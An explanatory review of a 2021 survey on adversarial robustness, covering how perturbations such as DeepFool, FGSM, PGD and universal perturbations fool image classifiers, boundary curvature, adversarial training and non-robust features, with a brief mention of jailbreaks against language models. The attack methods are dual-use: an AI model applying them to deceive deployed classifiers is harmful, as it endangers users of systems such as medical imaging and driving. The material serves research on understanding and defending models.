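# "Optimism in the Face of Adversity": the survey by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard on what adversarial robustness reveals about deep learning

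## What the survey argues and the definitions it rests on

Adversarial robustness is the study of how machine learning models behave when someone alters their inputs to cause mistakes. Most of the work concerns neural networks that classify images. In one well-known illustration, a network labels a photograph of a whale correctly, then labels it "turtle" after a change to the pixels that a person would not notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, and most researchers since then have treated it as a security problem. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2021), a survey by Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez, Apostolos Modas, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard, treats it mainly as evidence of how neural networks work.

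Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and Frossard worked at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Moosavi-Dezfooli had completed his doctorate there under Frossard and moved to ETH Zürich by the time the article appeared. EPFL's repository dates the preprint to 19 October 2020. The *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, published the final version in May 2021 (volume 109, issue 5, pages 635–659), in a special issue on machine learning and deep neural networks.

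### From the earlier geometric work to the survey

The group had been moving towards this position for about five years. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) presented a fast method for finding very small perturbations, and remarked in passing that such perturbations help to show which features a classifier uses. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017), an overview for signal-processing engineers, argued that the vulnerability matters "beyond the practical security implications" because it reveals the geometry of what a network has learned. Much of the survey's vocabulary is already in that article. The survey adds a much longer argument about features and generalisation, and a review of the uses of robust networks outside security.

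The 2017 article also contains a toy problem that illustrates the later thesis. Every image shows a white stripe on black, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The vertical-stripe images then have a tiny amount *a* added to every pixel, and the horizontal-stripe images have *a* subtracted from every pixel. If the stripes have equal area, a classifier that adds up the pixels makes no errors, and neither does one that detects the stripe's direction. Shifting every pixel by slightly more than *a* can defeat the first classifier, but defeating the second requires turning the stripe. Perturbing the images therefore distinguishes two classifiers that have the same test accuracy. Fawzi and colleagues suggested that deep networks resemble the first classifier, in that they rely on "proxy concepts" where people rely on strong visual ones.

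By 2020 most research on adversarial robustness followed a cycle in which one group published an attack, another published a defence against it, and a third broke the defence. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe this as an arms race that the attackers were winning, since most defences failed and some only hid a network's weaknesses from the attack their designers had in mind. They don't catalogue attacks or defences, and they refer readers to other reviews for the attacks. Near the end they complain that the cycle has kept researchers from seeing what else robustness might be used for.

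Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took a similar view in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. They listed security as one of three common reasons to study the subject, and thought the gap between people and machines under attack pointed to a fundamental difference in how the two make decisions.

*Position*, a 2025 paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues on the state of the field, calls robustness to small bounded perturbations "largely unsolved to this day". It therefore seems sensible that the survey did not tie its value to a successful defence. But *Position* also argues that the field has struggled even to understand fully why the vulnerabilities exist, and the survey aims to get an explanation from those same vulnerabilities.

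### Classifiers, boundaries and perturbations

A classifier is a function *f* that assigns each input *x* one of a fixed set of labels. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, *x* is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable weights θ to compute a score for every label, and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label *y* a low probability. Engineers want a low loss on all images of the relevant kind, but they can only minimise it on the images they have, so they check the result on a test set kept out of training.

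The labels divide the input space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the regions meet. An adversarial perturbation *r* is a step that carries *x* over the boundary. The shortest such step solves a constrained minimisation:

minimise ‖r‖ₚ over all r, subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖r‖ₚ is an Lp norm, which measures the size of the step. L2 is ordinary distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. The margin of *x*, written Δ(x), is the size of the solution, which is the distance from *x* to the boundary.

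A linear classifier with two labels uses only the sign of w·x + b, so its boundary is flat and the L2 distance from x to the boundary is Δ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. The shortest path to the boundary runs along *w*. Deep networks have no such formula. Solving the problem exactly is generally infeasible, so attackers approximate the solution by following the input gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

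Many attacks instead fix a budget ε and look for the perturbation with ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε that raises the loss most. The survey covers both versions with one general formulation, which consists of an objective to optimise and a set C of permitted perturbations. C can be defined by rotations or colour changes instead of an Lp limit.

### Two measures of robustness

From these two kinds of attack come two ways to score a network. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the network still labels correctly when each one carries the most damaging perturbation within the budget:

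worst-case accuracy at ε = probability that f(x + r) = y, with r the worst perturbation of size at most ε

The geometric measure is the average distance from the data to the boundary:

average distance = average of Δ(x) over the data

Worst-case accuracy depends on the budget assumed for the attacker. In the stripe problem with images of 100 by 100 pixels and *a* = 0.001, every image lies exactly 0.1 from the adding-up classifier's boundary in L2 distance. The classifier scores 100% against an attacker with a budget of 0.05 and zero against one with a budget of 0.2, while the average distance is 0.1 in both cases. Someone defending a real system needs the budget because it describes the threat. For the survey's purpose of finding out what a network has learned, the average distance is more suitable because it doesn't depend on a budget chosen by the experimenter.

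Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call robustness in the geometric sense purely a property of the classifier. It doesn't depend on the attacker's strength, but it does depend on the norm and on the images averaged over. The average can also hide how widely the distances vary. A network with half its images at distance 0.1 from the decision boundary and half at 1.9 has the same average as a network with all of them at 1.0, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could change half of the first network's answers and none of the second's. The measure also ignores whether the labels are correct, so it should be read alongside accuracy. A classifier that gives every image the same label has no decision boundary and is therefore infinitely robust by this measure.

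*DeepFool* reports early numbers of this kind, dividing the size of each perturbation by the size of the image. On ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, the perturbations needed to change a network's classification averaged 0.0027 for a network called CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet was more accurate (31.3% error against 42.6%) but more fragile.

In practice, both measures can overstate robustness, because an attack may not find the smallest or worst perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scored one small network for handwritten digits at 0.2 with their own method and at 1.0 with a cruder one-step attack, which made the network look five times as robust. Mathematical verification avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label, but at the time of the survey it required a lot of computation and worked mostly for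 particular types of classifier.

The standard way to make a network more robust is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training objective:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over r in C of L(x + r, y; θ) ]

The inner maximisation searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. In practice, training alternates between the two. Fawzi and colleagues had already published a version of this formulation in 2017, taken from earlier work on robust optimisation. In the same year, Aleksander Madry and colleagues focused on it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and insisted on first specifying precisely which attacks the network should resist.

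The survey ranks adversarial training among the most effective defences known, but notes that it can require up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training and that robustness to one type of perturbation may not provide robustness to another.

### The thesis, and the premise it needs

The central claim of the survey is that adversarial examples reflect the way a network reaches its decisions and are not just loopholes in its functioning. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues support it with four observations:

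- Adversarial examples turn up in most applications of deep learning, among them the analysis of time series and the reconstruction of medical images.
- They are easy to compute. *DeepFool* needed under a second per image for GoogLeNet on a modest graphics card.
- They transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one network will often fool another trained on the same data.
- They are alike from one input to the next, so much so that a single "universal" perturbation can change the label of most images.

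The authors write that these properties "hint" at their conclusion, which seems the right strength of word. The reasoning is roughly that if adversarial examples were accidents of the weights from one training run, a perturbation computed on one network should do little harm to another, and a perturbation that works on one image should be useless on the next. Neither is the case, so the cause must be something the networks share. The obvious candidate is the patterns in the data that training picks up.

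The argument depends mostly on transfer and similarity, because a systematic defect in how engineers build networks would be just as widespread and easy to exploit. There is little doubt that perturbations transfer, and *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) still lists this among the known facts. But networks that share a dataset usually share much of their design and training method too, and Fawzi and colleagues conceded in 2017 that nobody formally understood why perturbations transfer. To tell whether the cause is a common defect or a common set of patterns, researchers need experiments on the patterns themselves, in particular on non-robust features, which predict the label on new data but which a small perturbation can reverse.

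The argument also rests on an explicit premise that more than one function can fit the training data and generalise to new data. This must hold if a network's fragile behaviour is also the reason for its good test results. People and networks would compute two such functions, both accurate but using different information. The premise is true by construction in the stripe problem, but it is an empirical question for real images.

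A month after the preprint, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provided good independent evidence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two of these networks, equally accurate on the ordinary test set, gave different answers on 16% of its images. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data.

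Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard took up the idea with Itamar Franco Salazar Reque in *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (April 2021). They built artificial images with two channels, either of which was enough to give the label, then blanked out one channel at a time to see which the trained network used. In many configurations it used one and ignored the other completely. More recent work studies the Rashomon effect, the existence of many near-optimal models for one task. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) again reports that random starting weights and the order of the data typically produce distinct networks that generalise almost equally well.

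The premise therefore looks safe, though it explains less than one might think. D'Amour and colleagues show that networks differ from run to run, while the survey's argument depends on what they have in common, since their adversarial examples transfer. Both can be true if training picks at random among many solutions that nearly all rely on similar fragile patterns. In that case, the interesting question is why training favours these solutions, which is a question about inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others. The survey leaves open whether the fragile patterns add accuracy that nothing else in the images can supply. If they do, a classifier that did not use them would be somewhat worse on the test set, and so would not be an equally good alternative.

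### Limits the authors set themselves

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say that fragile networks raise serious safety concerns in autonomous driving and medical imaging, but they are optimistic about what researchers can learn from this weakness.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also acknowledge that the geometric findings come mainly from computer vision. They expect most of them to carry over to text or tabular data in principle, but only where an Lp norm is a sensible measure of closeness, as it can be for the vectors a language model uses to represent words. Much of the field has since moved to language models, where this condition is hard to meet. Researchers now study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Rando and colleagues point out that no bound comparable to an Lp limit makes sense for jailbreaks, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt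 was. Text is also discrete, which makes gradient-based attacks less effective, and the strongest attacks often come from human experts. Language models therefore have no agreed distance Δ(x) to average, and adversarial inputs are harder to compute for them than for image models.

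## How adversarial perturbations measure a network's decision boundary

An adversarial perturbation's length estimates an image's distance from the network's decision boundary, and its direction shows how the boundary is oriented near that image. Much of what the survey claims about the boundary's shape is based on many such measurements.

### The shortest step to the boundary

If the decision boundary is smooth, the smallest L2 perturbation that moves an image *x* onto it points along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If it met the boundary at any other angle, some neighbouring point of the boundary would be closer to *x*. Attacks only approximate the smallest perturbation, so in practice they only give an approximate normal.

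DeepFool finds the perturbation by repeatedly treating the network as linear. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a score f(x). Each round replaces *f* with its tangent at the current point and moves to where the tangent reaches zero:

step = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score. DeepFool then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. For example, if the image is a single pixel x that starts at 3 and the score is x² − 1, the boundary is at x = 1 and the successive steps move x to 1.67, 1.13 and 1.01. With more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to every rival label's region in each round and steps towards the nearest. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

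Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concede that DeepFool's greedy procedure may miss the smallest possible perturbation, but it seems to get close. On one network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, its perturbations averaged 0.023 of the image's size and took 1.1 seconds per image to compute. Szegedy's optimisation method averaged 0.024 and took over 50 seconds. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues infer from the success of such simple methods that the boundary is fairly smooth near the data. This is reasonable, though strictly a successful attack shows only that the gradient leads to some nearby point on the boundary.

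### Random noise and worst-case noise

Take a linear classifier and an image at distance Δ from its flat boundary. An attacker moves straight along the normal *n* and needs a step of length Δ. Random noise moves the image in a random direction *v* (a vector of length 1), and a step of length *t* along *v* changes the distance to the boundary by only t(v·n). The squares of the D coordinates of *v* add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/D. The overlap v·n is therefore typically around 1/√D in size, and the noise needs a length of about

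t ≈ √D × Δ

For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072 and √D is about 55. If an image lies 0.1 from the boundary, random noise typically has to reach a length of about 5.5 to change its label. For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, √D is about 388. By this estimate, GoogLeNet's average adversarial perturbation, which is 0.0019 times the image's size, corresponds to random noise about three-quarters as large as the image.

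Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved more generally that an attacker who can only use *m* randomly chosen dimensions needs a perturbation of about √(D/m) × Δ. With 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation is about 10 times Δ, which may still be too small to see.

They also extended the result to curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is very small. Noise moves an input about √D × Δ, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary, and over a distance *s* in that direction a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about s²/2R. For the bend to be small compared with Δ, R must be much larger than DΔ/2, which on CIFAR-10 is about 1,500 times the margin. Deep networks could easily have violated this condition, but the estimates were very accurate on several of them, which suggests that their boundaries are close to flat in most directions.

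Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that networks make too many errors in noise, and that nearby adversarial examples follow from this. Networks are more often described as resistant to noise but not to attacks. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel also shifts an image along the normal to a flat boundary with standard deviation σ, so it crosses a boundary 2.33σ away in 1% of cases. On CIFAR-10, the full noise vector has a length of about 55σ. So if a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, there is an adversarial example at about one twenty-fourth of the length of the noise. Gilmer and colleagues found such errors around most CIFAR test images, even in networks trained on noise.

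*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) partly supports this reading. In an artificial visual task with a known true boundary, training with Gaussian noise removed roughly 90% of adversarial errors. But ordinary test errors clustered near the true boundary, while adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, which makes it harder to see the two as the same kind of error.

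If the boundary is flat, one number, Δ, fixes both the error rate in noise and the size of the smallest perturbation, so I see no factual disagreement to settle. The error rate can change without a matching change in the smallest perturbation only where the boundary bends.

### Nearly flat, with a few sharp bends

The survey describes networks as approximately linear near the data and also as sharply curved in some directions. Both can be true, as one can see by expanding the loss ℓ around an image to second order:

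ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

Here *g* is the input gradient, and H, the Hessian, is the 3,072-by-3,072 matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in input space, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along each. In trained networks nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are large. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are zero. A random step is spread over all 3,072 directions, so the curvature along it averages 100/3,072, or about 0.03, while the curvature along the one curved direction is 100.

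An adversarial perturbation that follows the gradient moves partly along the most curved direction, much more than a random step would. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the overlap between these two directions in a standard CIFAR-10 network. It averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

This weakens the survey's explanation that gradient-based attacks succeed because networks are locally linear. When each pixel could change by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) left the same type of network with 38.0% accuracy. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which recomputes the gradient after each small step, left it with 0.2% after twenty steps. If the loss were linear over that distance, one step would work as well as twenty. Instead, the initial gradient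 becomes less useful as the perturbation grows.

### Directions shared by images and networks

According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, normals to the decision boundary measured at different images are strongly correlated and together span only a small part of the input space. The directions in which the boundary curves sharply also recur from image to image. These similarities would explain universal perturbations, single patterns that change the network's label for most images.

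If the normals at all images lie within the same 30 dimensions, a random vector within those dimensions typically has an overlap of about 1/√30 with each normal, so it needs to be about 5.5 times as long as the margin instead of 55 times. A carefully chosen vector can do better. If the boundary is flat, though, a step that takes one image towards it may take another away. Curvature can remove this difficulty because the term ½ rᵀHr is the same for *r* and −*r*. If the loss curves upwards along a shared direction, a long enough step either way raises it. Universal perturbations lie mostly in the space of shared, highly curved directions, which fits this account.

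The same arithmetic explains how perturbations transfer between networks. A perturbation along the normal of one network brings the image closer to another network's boundary in proportion to the overlap between their normals. If the overlap is 0.5, a perturbation twice as long as the second network's margin is enough to cross its boundary; if the normals are unrelated, it must be around 55 times as long. The survey reports that different networks have aligned spaces of normals, which makes transfer unsurprising but leaves open why separately trained networks have similarly oriented boundaries.

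### Does flattening the loss make a network robust?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began their 2018 study by examining how adversarial training changes curvature. They took a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and trained it further on adversarial examples from DeepFool. The large eigenvalues of the Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply. The network became harder to fool, and the gap between weak and strong attacks nearly closed, with accuracy at 61.0% under one-step FGSM and 56.9% under twenty-step PGD.

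They then derived a bound on the distance to the boundary. Let *c* be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A step of length α raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να². Setting this equal to *c* and solving for α gives

distance ≥ (‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The bound is exact when the gradient points along the most curved direction. In that case, if ‖g‖ and *c* are both 1, the distance is 1 at zero curvature, 0.73 at curvature 1 and 0.36 at curvature 10. With the overlap of 0.43 found in the standard network, the paper's matching upper bound at curvature 10 is 0.41, so the bound stays fairly tight. The bound assumes that the second-order expansion holds all the way to the boundary. The comparison between networks also assumes that they have the same gradient and *c*, but training changes both.

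The bound therefore leaves open whether adversarial training works *by* reducing curvature or reduces it as a side effect. To find out, the authors flattened the loss directly and checked whether robustness followed. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here *z* is a direction built from the signs of the gradient and *h* is a small step. The penalty grows when the gradient changes over that step. Unlike adversarial training, this method does not train the network to classify perturbed images correctly. Training with the penalty started from normally trained networks and ran for 20 passes through the data. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet, under twenty-step PGD with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255.

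| Network and images | Normal training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 36.3% is good evidence that low curvature accounts for much of these networks' robustness. The abstract overstates the result by calling it "on par with adversarial training", since the penalty falls short of adversarial training by 7.4 points on ResNet-18, 4.4 on WideResNet and 4.6 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The body of the paper more accurately describes the result as "slightly worse", and the authors suggest that either higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings caused the gap. The adversarial training figures for CIFAR-10 also come from an earlier paper by Madry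 and colleagues, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

The curvature penalty held up under stronger attacks, though many defences of that period failed. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning, and tested it on 49 published models. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in 13 of them. The curvature-penalised networks lost under 3 points, ending at 33.7% and 38.5%, and Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet lost 3.0, ending at 44.0%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 from another group scored 43.2%, so the gap for that architecture seems closer to 9 or 10 points than 7.

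Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) compare the two methods more fairly in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, because they retrained both with the same architecture and a smooth activation function. Under their strongest attack, the curvature penalty scored 45.4% and adversarial training 48.8%, so poor settings probably explain some of the original gap. Their own method, which penalises the largest gap between the loss and its tangent within the attacker's allowed range, scored 51.1%. On ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255, it scored 47.0% against 39.7% for adversarial training, and took about a fifth of the training time.

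I think this is the best support for the survey's view that flatness is a general property of robust networks and not just a by-product of adversarial training. However, Qin and colleagues' method also searches for a worst-case point around each image, so it is closer to adversarial training than the original penalty was.

Lower curvature doesn't always bring more robustness, though. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) varied the activation function, the nonlinear function applied inside each layer. On CIFAR-10, replacing the standard ReLU with the low-curvature SiLU cut the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 33.2 points to 7.2, but nearly all of the reduction came from lower training accuracy. Test accuracy under attack was 49.3% with ReLU and 48.9% with SiLU. On the harder CIFAR-100, SiLU raised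 test accuracy under attack from 18.8% to 24.3%, but stopping the ReLU network's training early did just as well. All these networks were adversarially trained, so perhaps further flattening could add little.

Curvature can also be used to guarantee robustness. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) compute a provable upper limit on a network's curvature, layer by layer, and put it into a formula of the same form as the 2018 bound. The result is a proven guarantee, whereas the 2018 bound relied on a local approximation. With a gradient of 1, a score gap of 1 and a curvature limit of 10, no perturbation shorter than 0.36 can change the label. If the curvature limit is low enough, this guarantee is stronger than those based only on how fast the network's output can change.

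### When training bends the loss

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, mainly because it runs a many-step attack on every batch of images. A one-step attack takes less computation and works when the allowed perturbations are small, but when they are slightly larger, the network can abruptly become vulnerable again. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

This happens because the loss is not close to linear around the image. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves as far as the perturbation budget allows. This finds a damaging perturbation only if the gradient still points the right way at the end of the step. Training minimizes the loss only at that endpoint, and it can do so by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the image is misleading. The one-step examples then become harmless, but other perturbations of the same size still cause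 misclassification.

On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that networks trained against one or two steps of PGD classified about 84% of clean images correctly but 0.0% under a strong attack. Accuracy under attack was 45.9% when training used four PGD steps and 46.1% when it used sixteen. In the networks that failed, the loss deviated from its linear approximation about a hundred times more than in the others. When the researchers instead used two steps to penalise this deviation, accuracy under attack was 44.5%. Even a weak search could evidently produce a robust network, as long as the training objective kept the loss close to linear.

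### Margins as predictors of generalisation

The distance to the boundary may also indicate how well a network will do on new data. In support vector machines, an older type of classifier, a wide margin limits the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. Jiang and colleagues (2019) looked for the same relationship in deep networks. They measured the distances from training images to the boundary, both at the input and at inner layers, and summarised the distribution with a few statistics. A simple model fitted to those statistics could estimate a network's generalisation gap without test data. The survey describes the precision as good but gives no figure.

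This correlation across networks doesn't establish that widening the margins would narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and adversarial training suggests otherwise. It widens the margin at the input by moving the boundary away from the data, yet Singla and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ReLU scored 98.9% on clean training images and 83.7% on clean test images, a gap of 15.2 points. The normally trained ResNet-18 in the table above scored 94.9% on test images, so its gap can't exceed 5.1 points.

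## What fragility shows about the features networks learn and prefer

If a small step in some direction changes a network's answer, the network may be using that direction to classify. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers collected adversarial perturbations for many images, found the main directions among them and removed everything else from the test images. The network's accuracy barely changed. But the same directions can carry large, visible differences between classes, so the result doesn't show that an attacker's tiny changes are informative in themselves.

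### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, isolated those tiny changes in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on a standard set of images.
2. Pick a target label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another one.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network answer with the target label.
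4. Save the perturbed image with the target as its label. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
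| Perturbed, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing.

The stripe problem, with its offset of +*a* per pixel for vertical stripes and −*a* for horizontal ones, helps explain how this is possible. Suppose the first network only adds up the pixels. To make it classify a vertical stripe as horizontal, an attacker subtracts 2*a* from every pixel. The image still shows a vertical stripe, but it now has the offset of a real horizontal-stripe image. With random targets, the stripe's direction no longer predicts the label in the new training set, but the offset predicts it perfectly. A second network therefore learns the offset, and because real images have it too, the network classifies them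 correctly. By the same reasoning, the CIFAR-10 perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real images of cats and dogs.

The fixed rule is a harder test. If every dog picture is labeled "cat", a network can fit those labels by recognizing the visible dog, but a network that learned only this would get every real dog wrong. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, so it must have learned a lot from the perturbations even though it could also use visible features. The fixed rule also addresses a possible flaw in the random version, where the perturbation might slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it could account for only a small amount of test accuracy.

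Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on relabelled images made with one ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that did better on clean test images. This is good evidence that perturbations transfer because networks learn similar fragile patterns, a claim on which the survey's argument depends.

A companion experiment has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image to keep only what an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. The new network was fairly robust, and they concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this test too, their new network kept 42.2% accuracy under pixel changes of up to 3 out of 255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8 out of 255 it kept only 2.0%,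 while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

Li, Wang and colleagues had noticed the same gap in *Adversarial examples are not real features* (2023) and, by Crawford and colleagues' account, suspected that robust features alone can't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues explain it differently. They built another set of images from the new network's internal features, and these looked like images built from an ordinary network. With ordinary training, the new network had apparently learned non-robust features again from images meant to exclude them. If so, the features a network learns depend on how it processes the images as well as on the dataset.

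### Non-robust features and shortcuts

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ

and robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

average of [ minimum over permitted r of y·f(x + r) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but not the second. In the stripe problem, the offset divided by *a* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so this feature's usefulness is 1. If an attacker may shift pixels by up to 2*a*, the worst case is −1 and the feature is non-robust. If the limit is *a*/2, the worst case is 0.5 and the same feature is robust. So whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbations one allows.

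The definition also covers unintended features. Goh pointed out that combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede this but argue that such combinations couldn't explain their results, since a network trained on them would not generalise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues still call the distinction vague, and think researchers mostly use it as loose shorthand for the fact that standard and robust networks separate the data differently.

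Shortcut features, also called spurious features, differ from non-robust features. A network might recognise cows by the grass behind them. Like a non-robust feature, the grass is useful on a test set from the same source as the training data, but it fails under distribution shift, such as when the cows are on a beach. The grass feature may still be quite robust in the adversarial sense, because no tiny perturbation can turn grass into sand. A fine pattern in the cow's coat, by contrast, could remain useful on the beach but be vulnerable to an adversarial attack. The survey reports a wide belief that networks do badly on shifted data because they rely on spurious features such as texture and background.

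"Optimism in the Face of Adversity" suggests making these distinctions rigorous with causal statistics, which separates variables that only correlate with the label from those causally connected to it. It mentions one practical method, in which people edit training examples by hand to steer a model away from spurious correlations, and compares this to adversarial training with a person choosing the perturbations. Causal analysis seems likely to help more with shortcuts than with fragility. The coat pattern is part of the cow, so a causal analysis might well keep it, but a small perturbation could still overwrite it.

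### Margins show which features a network uses

The relabelling experiment shows that fragile features exist, but not where they are in the image. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) looked for them by using a restricted version of DeepFool to measure the margin within chosen sets of directions. The paper has the same four authors as the survey.

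They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction gave the label and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified every test point correctly. Its median margin was 2.50 along the informative direction and 12.36 in the space orthogonal to it, where perturbations could combine any of the 99 noise directions. The orthogonal margin is larger than the typical length of the noise itself, which is about 10. When perturbations were restricted to three random noise directions, the median margin was 102. The network was therefore nearly, but not completely, invariant to the noise.

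Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative in photographs, so the authors split images into frequencies. Low frequencies are broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. On ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were fairly even, which suggests that the network used features across the whole range.

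To check whether the architecture alone produced these margins, the authors swapped low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved with the data, though not in an exact mirror image. The effect was less obvious on CIFAR-10 because the margins were already so even.

For CIFAR-10, they instead filtered the high frequencies out of the training images. A network trained on the filtered images became invariant to high frequencies and lost only about 3 points of accuracy on the original test set. But a network trained on the original images classified just 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly. Ordinary training evidently made the network rely heavily on fine detail that it could almost do without. This partly answers the earlier question of whether fragile patterns supply accuracy that nothing else can. CIFAR-10's high frequencies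 supply about 3 points of such accuracy, though some high-frequency patterns may be robust.

The boundary also disappeared when the authors continued training an ordinary network on filtered images. They conclude that a boundary lasts only as long as the training data contain the features that support it, and connect this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

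### How adversarial training changes the features

Adversarial training moves each training image only slightly, but it changes the decision boundary at much greater distances from the image. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in training were almost entirely low-frequency, yet the margin grew most at high frequencies.

A second artificial dataset suggests how this can happen. Two features each separated the classes perfectly. The first needed only a flat boundary but left the classes close together. Along the second, the classes alternated in widely spaced bands. When the size of the first feature was below 0.2, the network relied on the second and was almost invariant to the first. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly and used only the first. A small shift in the training points therefore determined which feature the network used, even though test accuracy was 100% either way.

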